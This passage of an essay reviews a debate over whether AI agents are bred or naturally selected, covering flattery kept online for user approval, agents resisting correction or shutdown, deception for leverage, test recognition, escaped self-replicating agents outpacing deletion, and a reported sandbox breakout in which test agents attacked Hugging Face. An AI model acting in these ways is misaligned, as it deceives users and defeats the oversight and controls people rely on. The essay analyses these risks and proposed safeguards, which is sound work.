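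Domestication also produces only the traits that breeders can recognise and select for. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every rule in their arithmetic market, yet a price on tokens still produced agents that were nearly always wrong. OpenAI controlled which version of GPT-4o went online and chose one that flattered its users. Neither result required an ecosystem. Boudry himself calls current models annoyingly sycophantic and attributes this to domestication. Under Hendrycks's definition, flattery that keeps a version online at users' expense would count as selfish, so the two sides could agree about GPT-4o while using different words for it.

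Ramsey and Tao (2026) argue that evolutionary AI is dangerous for reasons other than selfishness. If they are right, refuting the last step of Hendrycks's argument doesn't make such systems safe. The organisms in Ofria's experiment defeated his safeguard by stopping copying themselves during the test, even though they weren't competing with him for anything.

### How breeders could lose control

Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, argue that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders chose animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which hardly affect a farmer's ability to control them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may reduce the advantage that keeps people in charge.

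If a developer's more able candidates tend to be less willing to accept correction, selecting for ability alone will lower that willingness as a correlated response. In the same way, ranking customer-service agents by closures lowered the share of tickets they solved.

Boudry thinks there is no such link. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the machines are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He argues that a wish for self-preservation or dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. His example shows that a program can become more capable without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent with a bank account and permission to edit code has more ways to resist correction, so researchers need to measure the correlation in such agents.

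Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many people then select among the results. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later favour agents that attract attention or avoid its filters, and criminals may favour agents good at attacking computers.

Boudry replies that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and they selected for different traits because they wanted different things. He argues that similar differences among the people who select agents make it less likely that all agents will become selfish in the same way. He accepts that criminals may breed harmful agents, but blames the criminals, just as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

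Having many different breeders protects people only if the breeders aren't all under the same pressure. A tutor, a sales agent and a companion app serve different purposes, but the companies behind them may all keep the version with the most returning users. Selection could then favour versions that make users dependent on them in all three cases, even if none of the companies wants to harm its customers. Whether the process is blind evolution or breeding for profit matters little for preventing this harm, except that a regulator can change a breeder's incentives.

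*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists selection pressures as one of seven risk factors when many AI agents interact. Competition can favour aggressive or dishonest dispositions, and agents that adapt to one another can acquire capabilities that nobody intended. Models can also pick up undesirable dispositions from human data, without any competition.

### Judging agents by what they do

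The dispute continued in July 2026, when PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks on average. A developer that tests it on 3,000 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If the developer then runs 10,000 copies that each do 100 tasks a day, it can expect about 100 serious failures a day.

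Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a risk but points out that for millennia breeders chose dogs by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genes. The comparison leaves out the speed of copying. A dog breeder's mistake first affects one litter, while a company can give a new version to all its users within days, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think a deceptive agent could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further capabilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable changes. Boudry answers that deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver to have something at stake. A moth doesn't understand the false eyes on its wings, but moths with more convincing ones leave more descendants. He sees no such feedback for a deployed language model. It produces lies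 because it continues the kind of text it was trained on, and it would produce declarations of love just as readily when continuing a romance. When developers notice deception, they train the next model against it.

Many of the agents in Masumori and Ikegami's grid world and in Emergence World may have been continuing stories in this way. But a model's future can depend on how well it deceives, which Boudry denies. Companies keep versions that users like, and a user may like a version because it falsely assures them that their business plan is brilliant. This feedback is weaker than in moths because training may remove the trait from the next version.

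Boudry also relies on the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face survival pressures. This is how developers usually build models, but operators who disconnect whole agents for low scores, or let them run out of money, add the pressure that Drexler says is missing.

Boudry's confidence also depends on his doubts about instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable agent will protect itself because it can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. Many people who worry about AI expect this behavior, which wouldn't require a history of selection. Boudry considers the idea speculative and thinks current systems lack the kind of lasting drives that evolution gave animals. Someone who finds the idea convincing could accept everything he writes about domestication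 and still expect agents to resist shutdown.

### If agents escaped

Boudry finds it plausible that some agents will eventually reproduce without supervision, through an accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He and Müller and colleagues agree that such agents would be hard to eliminate, because any imperfect attempt to remove them would favour the ones best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

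Suppose each escaped agent copies itself every 20 days, and defenders find and delete an agent after 10 days on average. Each agent then makes an average of half a copy, so a release of 100 agents leads to about 100 copies in total before the line dies out. But if one copy in a hundred has a change that lets it survive for 30 days, about one of those copies can be expected to have it. That agent would make 1.5 copies on average, and its line could grow.

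Software may also adapt faster than bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a possibility raised by Müller and colleagues, in which a language model predicts what it needs to survive, then finds and adds suitable code. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from unrelated bacteria, but they can't look for them. An agent could also pass on anything it had learned during its lifetime.

Boudry expects an arms race, with neither side winning permanently. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and some alter their own code, but defenders have adapted before any virus infected every computer. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey. He thinks an escaped AI could threaten human existence only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond. He also expects that docile AIs would help people fight back.

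The comparison with parasites is weaker than the one with viruses. A parasite that destroys all its hosts usually dies with them, but Hendrycks argues that AIs might eventually stop depending on people. Boudry acknowledges one exception to his rule, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction, but replies that escaped AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as slower opponents. His argument therefore requires the domesticated AIs to keep up with the escaped ones and to remain loyal as developers make them more capable.

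A reader of Boudry's essay added in his favour that feral dogs keep some traits of their domestic ancestors, such as licking people more readily than biting them. Escaped agents would likewise start with the habits their developers gave them. How long those habits lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered copying, and on whether anyone had removed them before releasing the agents.

### Which controls they propose

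According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. Such control would be very hard to achieve over models whose weights are already public. They also propose a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Boudry supports this ban.

Müller and colleagues justify early regulation with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty isn't a reason to delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He gives the example of Denmark and other countries, which suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused many more clots than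 the vaccine did. He accepts that a real chance of catastrophe could justify more caution, but doubts that technical experts on AI understand goals and drives well enough to estimate that chance.

Despite the title of their reply, *The threat of evolvable AI is too grave to be left to intuition*, Müller and colleagues give weight to the similarity between their intuitions and Hendrycks's. That agreement is weak evidence about how soon the danger might arrive.

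*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests more specific rules. Regulators would ask whether a system can create new instances, keep inherited prompts or code, vary them, undergo selection and act on the outside world. Developers would sign each variant so that they could revoke it. They would also run it in an isolated environment and test in advance whether it can be shut down. Agents couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. An operator could adopt most of these rules without settling whether AI evolution is closer to selective breeding or to natural selection.

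### What would count as evidence

None of the main participants denies that agents vary, but selection requires them to vary in traits that matter. A million agents with the same model and prompt offer very little variation to select from. Auditors could give many deployed agents the same tasks and measure differences in honesty and in how readily they stop when told to. Large differences would support Hendrycks's first premise. If agents on the same model behaved almost identically whatever their prompts, there would be far less variation than the number of agents suggests.

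To establish heredity, researchers would need to know whether a trait survives retraining. Rana and Singh propose that developers record each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memory, tools and any models merged into it. Selection could build on a deceptive habit if a line of agents kept it through several releases, but Boudry expects developers to usually eliminate such habits by the next release, which would prevent this.

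Competition plainly affects which agents spread. To find out whether unsafe behaviour is part of the reason, researchers could compare agents of similar price and ability. If those with weaker limits gained customers faster, that would support Hendrycks. If customers avoided them, or fines and bans outweighed their gains, the market would be domesticating its agents.

Testing the claim about selfishness requires comparing the agents that survive many rounds with the ones that don't. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment and that newer models score better on tests of it. This counts in favour of domestication, but models that had learned to recognise the tests would also score better. Tests that the agents couldn't distinguish from their ordinary work would be more convincing.

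A breeder scenario differs from an ecosystem in that people control copying. The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be a line of agents that kept producing altered copies for several generations after its operator withdrew permission and tried to stop it. If revoking accounts and keys reliably ended every such line, people would still control reproduction. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These experiments show that agents can copy themselves, which is the first step towards an ecosystem. But as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, evolution didn't produce this ability, and copying once doesn't establish a lineage.

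Agents would also need computing power that nobody had approved. A self-supporting agent such as an Automaton would have this only if it could pay for its servers from its own earnings and its owner couldn't cut it off. An agent could instead steal computing power. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills, had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A reader of Boudry's second essay saw the attack as a form of self-preservation and replication. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack shows that agents can get into outside systems without permission. It would be evidence of natural selection if the agents that got in had left more successors than the others, and those successors had inherited whatever made the break-in possible.
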